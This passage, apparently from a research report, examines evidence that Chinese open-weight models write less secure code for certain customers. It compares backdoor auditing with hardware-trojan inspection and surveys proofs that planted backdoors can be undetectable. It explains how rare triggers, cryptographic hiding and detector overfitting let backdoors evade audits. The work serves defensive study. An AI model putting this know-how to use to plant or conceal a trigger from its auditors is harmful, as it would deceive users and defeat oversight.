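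Hirundo then edited the model's weights to remove its pro-Beijing slant and repeated the test, and all three gaps were no longer statistically significant. The company concludes that the flaw is in the weights and that removing the slant removes it. The first conclusion is nearly trivial, since Hirundo ran the model itself with nothing else attached. The second needs a control that retrains the model just as heavily on something unrelated to politics, because any substantial retraining might have disturbed gaps this small. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this to the type of organisation and no longer to the country.

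Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that the result favours Hirundo's business. Uren also objects to Hirundo's description of the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as "early evidence of backdoors", since CrowdStrike had proposed an accidental cause. Hirundo concedes in an appendix that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap deliberately. As of 1 November 2026, nobody outside the company had replicated the result. Booz Allen's finding on Qwen3-Coder comes closest to supporting it, with an effect in the same direction but on a different measure.

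### Two studies that found no security gap

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SECDRIFT*, tested whether naming an industry changes the security of a model's code. They gave seven models nine tasks, each inviting a different kind of flaw. Each task had a neutral prompt and two prompts for each of eight sectors, such as defence or nuclear power. One used the sector's vocabulary, and the other also described the workplace. They ran every prompt five times on each model, for a total of 5,355 evaluations. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from the neutral prompts, 13.2% of those from prompts with sector vocabulary and 11.4% of those from prompts with the full description. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and no individual sector differed significantly from the neutral prompts.

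This doesn't refute the three company studies, because the prompts named sectors, not nationalities. A request about a defence archive in no particular country doesn't name a customer the model might disfavour. The main results also pool six models, only two of them Chinese, and one of those, DeepSeek-R1, returned code for just 43% of its prompts. The study used Amazon's hosted copy of R1, which may not behave like the raw weights that CrowdStrike ran, since Arbabi and Kerschbaum found no unusual political slant in an Amazon-hosted R1. The test could reliably detect only sector effects of about nine points or more, so it would often have missed a gap the size of CrowdStrike's.

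The scanners also missed real flaws. They reported nothing in six of the nine categories, so Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from those categories and found 24 that were vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs they checked for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The missed flaws were no more common under the full sector descriptions (6 of 32 programs) than under neutral prompts (8 of 29), although the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Hirundo's method of attacking the running app would have caught many of the missed flaws.

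*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) varied the nationality, gender and experience of the programmer, not the customer. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on more than 35,000 programs. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern, but mentioning these irrelevant details lowered the share of correct programs from Gemini by 1.54 points on average and raised it for GPT-OSS by 3.4 to 5.7%. Nobody suspects these two American models of carrying a planted behaviour, yet the quality of their code changed when the prompt described a person. A small difference from the results of a neutral prompt is therefore normal, and only a difference that consistently favours one side needs a political explanation.

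### Noise, accident or intent

A gap in code quality between customers could come from measurement noise, a side effect of political training, or deliberate planting. The table lists the main comparisons that allow a rough interval. It is based on the assumptions that each CrowdStrike percentage comes from 250 answers and that all of Hirundo's apps count.

| Study and comparison | First rate | Second rate | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
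|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: control system in Tibet, against no customer | 27.2% | 19% | +8.2 | 1 to 16 |
| Luria: US contractor, against Chinese contractor | 70% | 59% | +11 | 1 to 21 |
| Luria: US contractor, against neutral, both asked for secure code | 74% | 59% | +15 | 2 to 28 |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran: defence sector, against neutral | 12.0% | 14.0% | −2.1 | −8 to 4 |

The three positive results are only just statistically significant, and the researchers chose them from larger sets of results. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions of the prompt with its baseline. By chance alone, about six would pass the usual significance test, and about three of those would show weaker code. Positive results were also more likely to be published, since a security company that found no gap would have had little to announce.

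Noise is still unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek-R1's results. Chance differences would appear as often for hospitals and retailers as for Tibet, but the modifiers that CrowdStrike names as significantly worse are Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. The refusals for Falun Gong are far too frequent to be chance. The case is weaker for Qwen3-Coder because it rests on one hand-picked task and a score with no error range.

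A side effect of training explains the R1 results well. The flaws CrowdStrike describes are miscellaneous: passwords written into the program, a missing login check, and in one case invalid PHP. Code that doesn't run wouldn't help a spy, because the customer would never install it. CrowdStrike also found the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model based on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers. That fits a broad bias against certain groups better than a rare secret trigger, which probably wouldn't have carried over to the smaller model.

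One of Booz Allen's examples suggests how a model might write weaker code by accident. MiniMax quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the code anyway, and the program called six software packages that do not exist. This is only one example, but a developer in any country might adopt a rule against helping with warfare, and a model that helps despite such a rule may do the job badly.

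This account fits American customers less well. Chinese censors suppress discussion of Falun Gong, but they have no reason to make a model avoid a US defence contractor. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) offers a possible link. It traces models' bias between countries to the later stage of training. Among the four Chinese developers tested, only Alibaba's Qwen showed a statistically significant shift in China's favour. When rating invented countries, Qwen put the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. Because these countries don't exist, the ratings suggest that Qwen has learned a general bias about names. That bias could also affect its code, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

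The main argument for intent is that the customers who get weaker code are the ones a Chinese intelligence agency would choose. A rise of a few points in the rate of weak code is also small enough to deny, and an agency that scanned thousands of companies for weak software might still find it worthwhile.

Hirundo's baseline is hard to reconcile with deliberate planting. Attacks broke into 59% of the apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a Chinese defence contractor, so a state that had designed the model to protect its friends and expose its enemies would have protected its friends very badly. The extra flaws for American customers are also no easier for Beijing to exploit than for anyone else, since BaxBench found them with ready-made attacks. Together with the Islamic State result and the lack of any consistent, useful flaw, this makes deliberate planting the least likely of the three explanations.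 An accident is the most likely explanation for R1. For Qwen3-Coder, the gap may be an accident, or there may be almost no gap to explain, since it nearly disappears when someone else measures it.

A larger replication would show whether the gaps are real. A tester would need about 390 running apps per customer to have a 90% chance of detecting Hirundo's 11-point gap, and about 550 programs per customer to have the same chance of detecting CrowdStrike's 8.2-point gap. The tester should fix the tasks in advance, attack the finished programs, and include customers that other governments dislike. The tester should also run the same test on several American models, because Booz Allen used only one and CrowdStrike published few details on the other models it tested.

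Replicating the result would not show whether the weaker code was accidental or planned. Examining the model's internal activity could help. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a pattern of activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. Researchers can strengthen or weaken this pattern and watch the political answers change. They could do the same while the model writes code. If the security gap grew and shrank with the political slant, the two would probably share a cause. If the gap did not change, the weaker code would need a separate explanation. A simpler test would use invented customers. A general attitude should extend to a defence contractor in the fictional country of Bretherland, while a behaviour planted against the United States would be less likely to.

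The most decisive experiment is still for another laboratory to test whether censorship training alone weakens a model's code, this time with a control. The laboratory would take a base model from outside China and train one copy to refuse questions about Falun Gong and repeat official positions, with no programming in the data. It would train a second copy to refuse questions about something harmless, such as medieval coins. If the first copy then wrote weaker code for a Falun Gong charity, and the second for a coin museum, training a model to avoid a topic would be enough to produce the effect. If neither did, the accidental explanation would be much less plausible, but that would not prove intent.

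## What chip inspection teaches about finding rare triggers

The companies that tested for weaker code could guess what might trigger it because they knew which customers Beijing would dislike, but an auditor looking for a secret trigger has no such clues. Engineers who inspect computer chips have worked on a similar problem for about twenty years, and their methods and mistakes suggest what model auditors should expect.

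### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. It can leak a secret key, bypass a security check or make the chip fail. Most trojans that researchers study do nothing until a rare trigger occurs, so the chip works normally in everyday use. In 2005, an advisory board of the US Department of Defense drew attention to the risk by publicly warning about the military's reliance on chips made abroad.

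A chip passes through several companies before it reaches a customer. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) lists three that could tamper with it: a vendor that sells ready-made circuit blocks, the company that combines them into a design, and the factory that makes the chip. A company that designs its own chip may need to suspect only the factory, while someone who buys a chip off the shelf may have to suspect all three. A company that downloads an open-weight model and doesn't trust its originator is in a similar position to the off-the-shelf buyer.

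Hardware trojans are still a hypothetical threat, as far as the public record shows. Krieg (2023) notes in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* that nobody had reported a real hardware trojan attack, and Bloomberg's story about spy chips on Supermicro boards remains unproven. Researchers therefore plant trojans in their own chip designs and try to find them, much as others plant backdoors in their own models.

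### Four kinds of inspection

In functional testing, which factories already use to catch manufacturing defects, the tester feeds inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. This can reveal a trojan only if the tester knows the correct outputs and one of the tests happens to set off the trigger. Trojan designers choose triggers that tests are unlikely to set off. In the examples that Shakya and colleagues describe, the chance that a trigger occurs ranges from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ down to 6.4 × 10⁻²³.

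The rarest of those triggers is a specific 16-bit value. Sixteen random bits would match it about once in 65,536 tries, but the trigger fires far less often than that, so it must depend on signals that seldom take the required values. If the 16 signals were independent, each would take its required value only about 4% of the time. To find such triggers, testers can choose inputs that stimulate the rarely active parts of a circuit. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early method of this kind worked well on small circuits but found fewer trojans as circuits grew.

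Side-channel measurement tests a chip's physical behaviour. Every circuit draws power, takes time to respond and gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and extra circuitry changes these slightly. The tester compares a suspect chip's readings with those of a golden reference, here a chip with no malicious changes, and looks for differences larger than the normal variation between chips. This can work even if the trigger never occurs, because a trojan's circuitry can affect power or timing while it is idle. But normal variation hides the effects of small trojans. In the 2014 journal version of their work on stealthy trojans, Becker and colleagues put the limit of detection at trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. On a chip with a billion transistors, a trojan of fewer than about 100,000 would probably escape.

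Obtaining the golden chip is itself a problem. The slides for *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) show this reference chip in a diagram, with the note "How to get it?" beside it. The usual answer is to take some chips apart and check them.

The third method is physical imaging. Inspectors strip a chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the photographs with the design files to find where the chip differs from the design. This is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. It also assumes that the design files are trustworthy. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that without a trusted baseline, interpreting the images becomes subjective and prone to error.

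Design-time checks happen before manufacture and need no golden chip. Engineers search the design for suspicious features, such as instructions that almost never run, or use formal verification to prove mathematically that the circuit has certain properties. These checks assume that the engineers can read the design and state in advance what it should do. Shakya and colleagues point out that vendors often deliver circuit blocks in closed or encrypted form, and that a trojan may satisfy every property the engineers thought to specify.

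### How many tests a rare trigger takes

Suppose that one random test sets off a trigger with probability *q*. The chance that *N* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

When *q* is small, a tester needs about 3/*q* tests for a 95% chance of success. The table applies this to several triggers. It assumes a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a tester who recognises the planted behaviour on sight.

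| Trigger | Chance per random test | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit value | 1 in 4.3 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 hours |
| The rarest trigger in Shakya and colleagues' examples | 6.4 × 10⁻²³ | 4.7 × 10²² | 1.5 billion years |
| Three exact tokens | 1 in 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 320 years |
| Any two of those three tokens, in the right places | 1 in 7.5 billion | 22 billion | 6.2 hours |
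| A topic that comes up in one prompt in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.03 seconds |

A million random tests would have only a 0.02% chance of finding the 32-bit trigger, but a fast machine can run billions. The trigger is therefore easy to find if the tester can set all 32 bits directly.

A trigger of three exact tokens is much harder to find. There are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences, and trying each once at a million a second would take about 107 years. Random testing would take longer because it repeats sequences, and a million runs a second is optimistic for a large model. An auditor could pack many sequences into one long prompt, but to cover them all the model would still have to read at least 3.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 225 times as many as Moonshot used in the further pretraining that produced Kimi K2.5.

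The fourth row shows how much the search time depends on whether the trigger must be exact. If any two of the three tokens were enough, the search would take hours instead of centuries. Microsoft found that garbled triggers often work, but an auditor can't count on this, since adversarial training made Anthropic's sleeper agents better at recognising their real trigger. Still, a calculation that assumes a trigger must match exactly, like a password, probably overstates the difficulty of finding it in many cases.

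Triggers defined by topic or meaning are far easier to hit, because thousands of wordings set them off. At one prompt a second, an auditor would need about eight hours to find the trigger in the last row. Dates are easier still if the auditor thinks to try them, because ten years contain fewer than 4,000 days.

With such triggers, recognising the response is harder than finding the trigger. Even a tester who already suspected the right customer would need hundreds of programs per customer to reliably detect the gap CrowdStrike reported. Someone planting a behaviour also has to choose between secrecy and convenience. An exact phrase is very hard to find by chance, but somebody must get it into the victim's prompts. A topic will come up in the victim's work without anyone's help, but it will also come up in the auditor's tests.

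### What imaging found and what it could miss

The best public test of imaging comes from Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They had four chips, with minimum feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and the design files for each. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files in 40 places, and the others, without knowing where, looked for mismatches between the files and images of the chips. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip.

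The comparison also produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up a chip, for a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. But real changes were so rare that they made up only about 7% of the flagged cells. This is acceptable if inspectors can recheck a cell quickly.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method and found all the planted changes. They also found cells that do different jobs but look the same in the images, including five pairs in the 28-nanometre technology. A trojan built by swapping those cells would have escaped the method despite its perfect score on the planted changes. The original 40 changes did not test for this weakness because the researchers who chose them weren't trying to find the swaps that were hardest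 to detect.

Dorschel and colleagues suggest that, as a practical defence, designers avoid cells that inspectors can't tell apart. This takes little effort, but it requires a designer who wants the chip to pass inspection. An honest model developer could do something similar by publishing its training data and keeping records that outsiders could check, but a dishonest one would have no reason to.

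Two earlier studies showed how a trojan could evade the usual inspections. In 2013, Becker and colleagues changed the electrical properties of existing transistors without adding any, so the wiring looked untouched. One target was a design based on Intel's random number generator. The altered version could produce numbers with only 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128, leaving an attacker about 4.3 billion possibilities to try. Its output still passed a standard set of randomness tests, and the design passed its built-in self-test.

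A year after the claim that this kind of change was nearly invisible, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope could reveal it if inspectors photographed a different layer of the chip. This took more work, since that layer required up to 16 times as many images, and only inspectors who knew to look for the change would find it.

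The other study, *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), used analogue circuitry to make a trojan as small as a single gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit, with a trigger that required an unlikely sequence of events. In their presentation of the work, the researchers explained that this exploited a gap between existing detection methods. Imaging and side-channel measurement catch large trojans, and earlier trojans had been large because they needed extra logic to hide from functional tests. Functional tests and design analysis catch small trojans that are always active. Using both approaches had seemed sufficient because no one had built a trojan that was both small and rarely active.

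A model auditor might likewise combine several methods and hope that each covers the others' weaknesses. That works only if at least one method can detect each hidden behaviour. But an originator can study the published methods before it releases a model.

### Benchmarks that made detection look easy

Most design-time detectors earned their reputation through results on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. It gave researchers a common test they badly needed. But each circuit's documentation describes the trojan and its location, and later work has found that many of the circuits are unrealistic.

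Krieg examined 83 of the collection's 106 designs and concluded that only three worked as real trojans. To qualify, a trojan had to behave as its documentation described, do harm, stay hidden and survive the process that turns a design into hardware. Many failed because routine design software would have removed or broken them. Some had triggers that apparently could never occur, while others used four-bit counters, which can run through all 16 of their values during ordinary tests. Catching these trojans does not show that a detector could catch a competent attacker's.

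Another objection, from Sarihi and colleagues, is that researchers using Trust-Hub know in advance that nearly every circuit contains a trojan. They built a test that mixed clean and infected circuits and rearranged the gates without changing what the circuits did. One machine-learning detector found nearly all the trojans before the rearrangement but between 0% and 80% afterwards, depending on the circuit and the rearrangement. When they added 16 clean designs to the detector's training data, the range fell to between 0% and 20%, because the detector had become too biased towards labelling circuits clean.

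Clean examples also matter because suspicion alone can harm the defender. Sarihi and colleagues cite earlier game theory work in which an attacker can do well by planting nothing, since the defender still spends money searching and may wrongly accuse a supplier.

The most recent criticism is the most relevant to models. Many Trust-Hub circuits are variants of the same few originals, with different trojans added. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, tested how well detectors work on an original circuit that was not in their training data. They took 16 circuits based on five originals and trained the same detectors three times, changing only how they divided the data between training and testing. They scored the detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed trojans and false alarms.

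One standard detector scored 0.914 when gates from all the circuits were mixed together. Its score fell to 0.636 when one whole circuit was kept out of training, and to 0.460 when every variant of one original circuit was kept out. The detector had apparently learned more about what the familiar circuits looked like than about trojans. In the families with several variants, 46,626 of the 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another circuit of the same family.

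Performance on unfamiliar circuits also varied widely. All three detectors in the study found over 90% of the trojan gates in one family and no more than 20% in another. Xiao and colleagues rightly warn against generalising from five families. Scores were lower for all five when the original circuit was unfamiliar, but even if there were no real effect, all five would shift in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

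Researchers who test backdoor detectors on language models could easily make the same mistake. They often start from a few popular models, such as Llama and Qwen, and plant backdoors in many copies of each. A detector that trains on some of the copies and succeeds on the others may partly be recognising the base model. A suspect originator's next major release could be unfamiliar in the same way that hurt the chip detectors. A fair test would keep a whole model family out of the detector's development, include clean models, and let people who want the detector to fail choose the backdoors.

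### Where the comparison with models holds and where it fails

Model auditors have a great advantage over chip inspectors because weights can be copied exactly. No two chips are physically identical, and imaging a chip destroys it, so inspectors have to assume that the remaining chips resemble the ones they took apart. Auditors can show that two copies of a model are the same with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents. If one laboratory finds a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, the finding applies to every unaltered copy. Exact copying also limits the developer. Crypto AG sold weakened cipher machines to selected customers, but a developer that publishes a single file for everyone would need a trigger that identifies the customer it wants to target.

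Measurement is also easier in open-weight models than in chips. A chip's power use is the summed activity of millions of transistors, plus noise, so the effect of a small trojan can be lost in normal variation. Models have no equivalent size limit, because an auditor can read every internal value directly, stop the model at any step, and repeat the run. The auditor's difficulty is knowing which values are abnormal.

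A backdoor also adds no extra parts to a model for an inspector to spot. A typical hardware trojan needs additional gates, which take up space and draw power. A model with a backdoor can have the same number of weights, in the same layers, as one without, which makes it more like the altered transistors that Becker and colleagues studied. The planted behaviour may also be spread across many blocks of the model, as Li and Kim found, so an auditor may have nothing as definite as a swapped cell on a chip to show a court or a minister.

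The comparison fails most seriously because language models have no equivalent of a chip's design specification. A chip's designers decide what each gate should do before anyone makes the chip, so Puschner and colleagues could identify a wrong cell by checking it against the design. A language model's developer can describe the training process and publish rules for the model's conduct, but neither specifies what the weights should be or what the model should output for each prompt. This also limits formal verification, because a rule such as "Never write insecure code" isn't precise enough for a mathematical proof.

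This also affects functional testing. A tester usually knows when a chip's output is wrong, but when a model leaves out a login check, the tester has to decide whether the flaw was planted or is one of the many ordinary mistakes models make. Some behaviours are wrong whatever the cause, such as uploading a file when nobody asked for an upload. Subtler ones are harder to judge, because a slightly slanted comparison of two ports has no correct version to check it against.

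A model's original release can serve as a golden reference for detecting an outsider's tampering, and comparing a suspect copy with it is easier than any chip inspection. But the encouraging results from imaging don't apply when the originator is the suspect, because Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assumed that the designer was honest and that any tampering happened later. If the design already contained the trojan, the chip would match it perfectly.

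Chip researchers are trying to detect trojans without a clean reference chip. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions to look for trojans that are always active, and *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) addresses those that need a trigger. *COVERT* (2026) addresses off-the-shelf hardware, for which buyers have the least to compare against. Several groups have tried the equivalent for models, searching the weights for signs of a trigger without a clean copy.

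A chip customer who holds the design can, in principle, pay a second factory to make the same chip and compare the two. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to have another laboratory repeat the training. That laboratory would need the originator's data and code, which most developers don't publish, and its model would still differ somewhat because large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. If the originator had planted the behaviour through the training documents, the new model would probably learn it too.

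## Mathematical limits on detecting a planted behaviour

Researchers keep improving methods for detecting hidden changes in chips and models, while others keep designing changes that those methods miss. Cryptographers have asked whether some backdoors could escape every feasible detection method, including those not yet invented. They have proved that such backdoors are possible in certain kinds of model, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The strongest of these proofs do not cover today's large language models.

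### Two meanings of "undetectable"

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) set out the formal definitions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as yes and no. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the model's answer on any application by altering the application very slightly. It could then sell applicants a tiny change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

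The definition compares an honest training procedure with one that also plants a backdoor. An auditor receives a model from one of the two and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *T* that runs in a feasible amount of time,

|Pr[*T* flags a backdoored model] − Pr[*T* flags an honest model]| ≈ 0.

The second probability is the test's false-positive rate. A test that flagged 60% of backdoored models would therefore also flag almost exactly 60% of clean ones, which makes it useless. "Feasible" here means polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

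A backdoor is much harder to hide from an auditor with weight access, who holds the complete model, than from one with query access, who can only send inputs and read the answers, as with a model behind an online service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has weight access.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

The query-access theorem applies to any classifier and any training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The idea comes from digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a trigger has the same property, a clever search is no more likely to find it than random testing, and someone who has seen several working triggers still can't make a new one.

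This theorem gives a backdoor less protection against an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the mechanism, so the auditor might notice it and reject the model. But the auditor still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, and so could not show what it does.

The weight-access theorem is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer trained with random Fourier features, a method that fixes the first layer at random numbers and trains only the output layer. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as finding a short path between points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Under that assumption, no feasible test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the backdoor closely resembles the one in Dual_EC,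 the random number generator with a hidden key. A similar theorem covers another simple type of one-layer network and assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another within a large random network of points.

Large language models have dozens of layers, and training normally changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their weight-access result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They did prove that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that ordinary training methods leave unchanged. But a company that fine-tuned such a network would soon notice that its training had no effect, and Cursor, for example, could not have made Composer 2 from one.

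### Backdoors that unlimited computing would not reveal

An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect the 2022 backdoor by solving the lattice problems. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for some deep networks, the honest and backdoored models are so statistically similar that no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs.

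Their bound depends on how much the first layer compresses the input. If it turns *n* numbers into *m*, the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false-positive rate is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a one-megapixel greyscale image compressed to 100 numbers, this is √(100/1,000,000), or 0.01. If half of all models had the backdoor, the best auditor would guess right about 50.5% of the time. The guarantee weakens quickly with less compression. At *m* = *n*/4 the bound is 0.5, which gives the attacker little protection.

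The theorem requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a limited range. Language models use whole numbers as inputs, but they normally learn their first layer, and nothing keeps their later layers within the required limits.

This backdoor also gives the key holder an unusual ability. For any input, they can produce a very different input that the model treats as almost the same. That could defeat an image-matching system, but it is very unlike making a model write insecure code for one customer.

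Hiding the backdoor requires no cryptographic assumption here. Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumption only to prove that outsiders cannot produce such pairs of inputs themselves. The 2022 paper did not examine whether outsiders could match its backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in its lattice-based version an outsider can do better without the key, so the backdoor was well hidden but gave the attacker no exclusive power.

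In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the 2022 work to a class of language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and note that even the models without a planted behaviour, used for comparison, must contain scrambled circuits. Ordinary language models contain no such circuits, so a model with them would look strange to an auditor.

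### The limits of planting through training data

Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models through training examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies only on the labels of those examples cannot use cryptography to hide the rule for which inputs count as triggers. If a model can learn this rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. The attacker's training would also fail if the rule were too hard for any feasible procedure to learn.

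Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This helps less when the originator is the suspect, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and only the originator has them unless an incident exposes some. Working out a trigger rule is also a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. And an originator can bypass the theorem by writing a mechanism directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did with a language model in 2024. Bogdanov and colleagues count that work among the empirical studies that do not prove undetectability.

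### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

A defender may do better by checking each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an ordinary function *f*, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker then makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

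If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is: it is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender wins reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

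Suppose *d* is a trillion and the trigger is an exact three-token sequence, which one random sequence in 3.4 × 10¹⁵ would match. Then *d*ε is about 0.0003, and the defender should nearly always win. Exact triggers are therefore easiest to catch in use when they are hardest to find by random testing. To change so few answers, the attacker has to choose a very odd function. The defender can expose it by learning more ordinary functions from its other answers and comparing their predictions with its answer on the suspicious input.

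This general method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a feasible defence, meaning one that runs with realistic computing power, exists for any class of functions that a feasible algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees with random inputs, the defence takes no more time than running the tree once. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no feasible defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no feasible defence works for every network that somebody could construct. One might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

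The defender also relies on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger in advance, the defender could do no better than guessing, even against some very simple functions. An originator can choose its own trigger, although it has less freedom if it wants to target one company.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor, and compares it to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see.

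The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction on a clock face with a huge number of hours, and gets 15% of questions wrong, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different values of *u* and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls to about 1% at most, even though the user never learns which questions the program gets wrong.

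A backdoor that targets one chosen input can also fail, because the user never has to rely on the model's answer to that input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. Their methods need only query access and assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the user can measure. For linear tasks, the number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables, although the basic method can multiply small errors by roughly the number of variables.

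With a proof, a company could be sure that its treatment had worked without knowing the trigger. But these proofs cover very little of what people use language models for. For example, there is no known way to split a request for a secure login page into random requests whose answers can be combined to produce the page. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

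The 2022 paper proposed the simpler remedy of adding random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. This disables triggers that depend on very small changes to the input, but an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger change.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

Under most of these theorems, a backdoor is undetectable if some computational problem is hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for that problem, the theorem would still be true but would no longer apply. AI systems produced major results in complexity theory and cryptography in autumn 2026, but none of the published results undermines the theorems.

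| Result | What the auditor has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), any classifier | Query access | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), the other one-layer network | Weights and training data | Finding a planted clique is hard |
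| Bogdanov and colleagues, some deep networks | Weights | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping outsiders from matching it |
| Christiano and colleagues, polynomial-size circuits | The full function and a suspicious input | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The best-known new result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. In October OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The saving is very small. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, the exponent is 0.97*n* for a million variables and 0.84*n* for a trillion.

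The backdoor theorems do not rely on that hypothesis. They mostly need certain problems to have no polynomial-time solution, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial time. It does not affect the planted clique assumption either, since researchers have long known a much faster method for that problem, which still takes more than polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the methods people already use. A practical proof that P = NP would undermine the theorems, because one-way functions could not then exist. The P = NP question was still open in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

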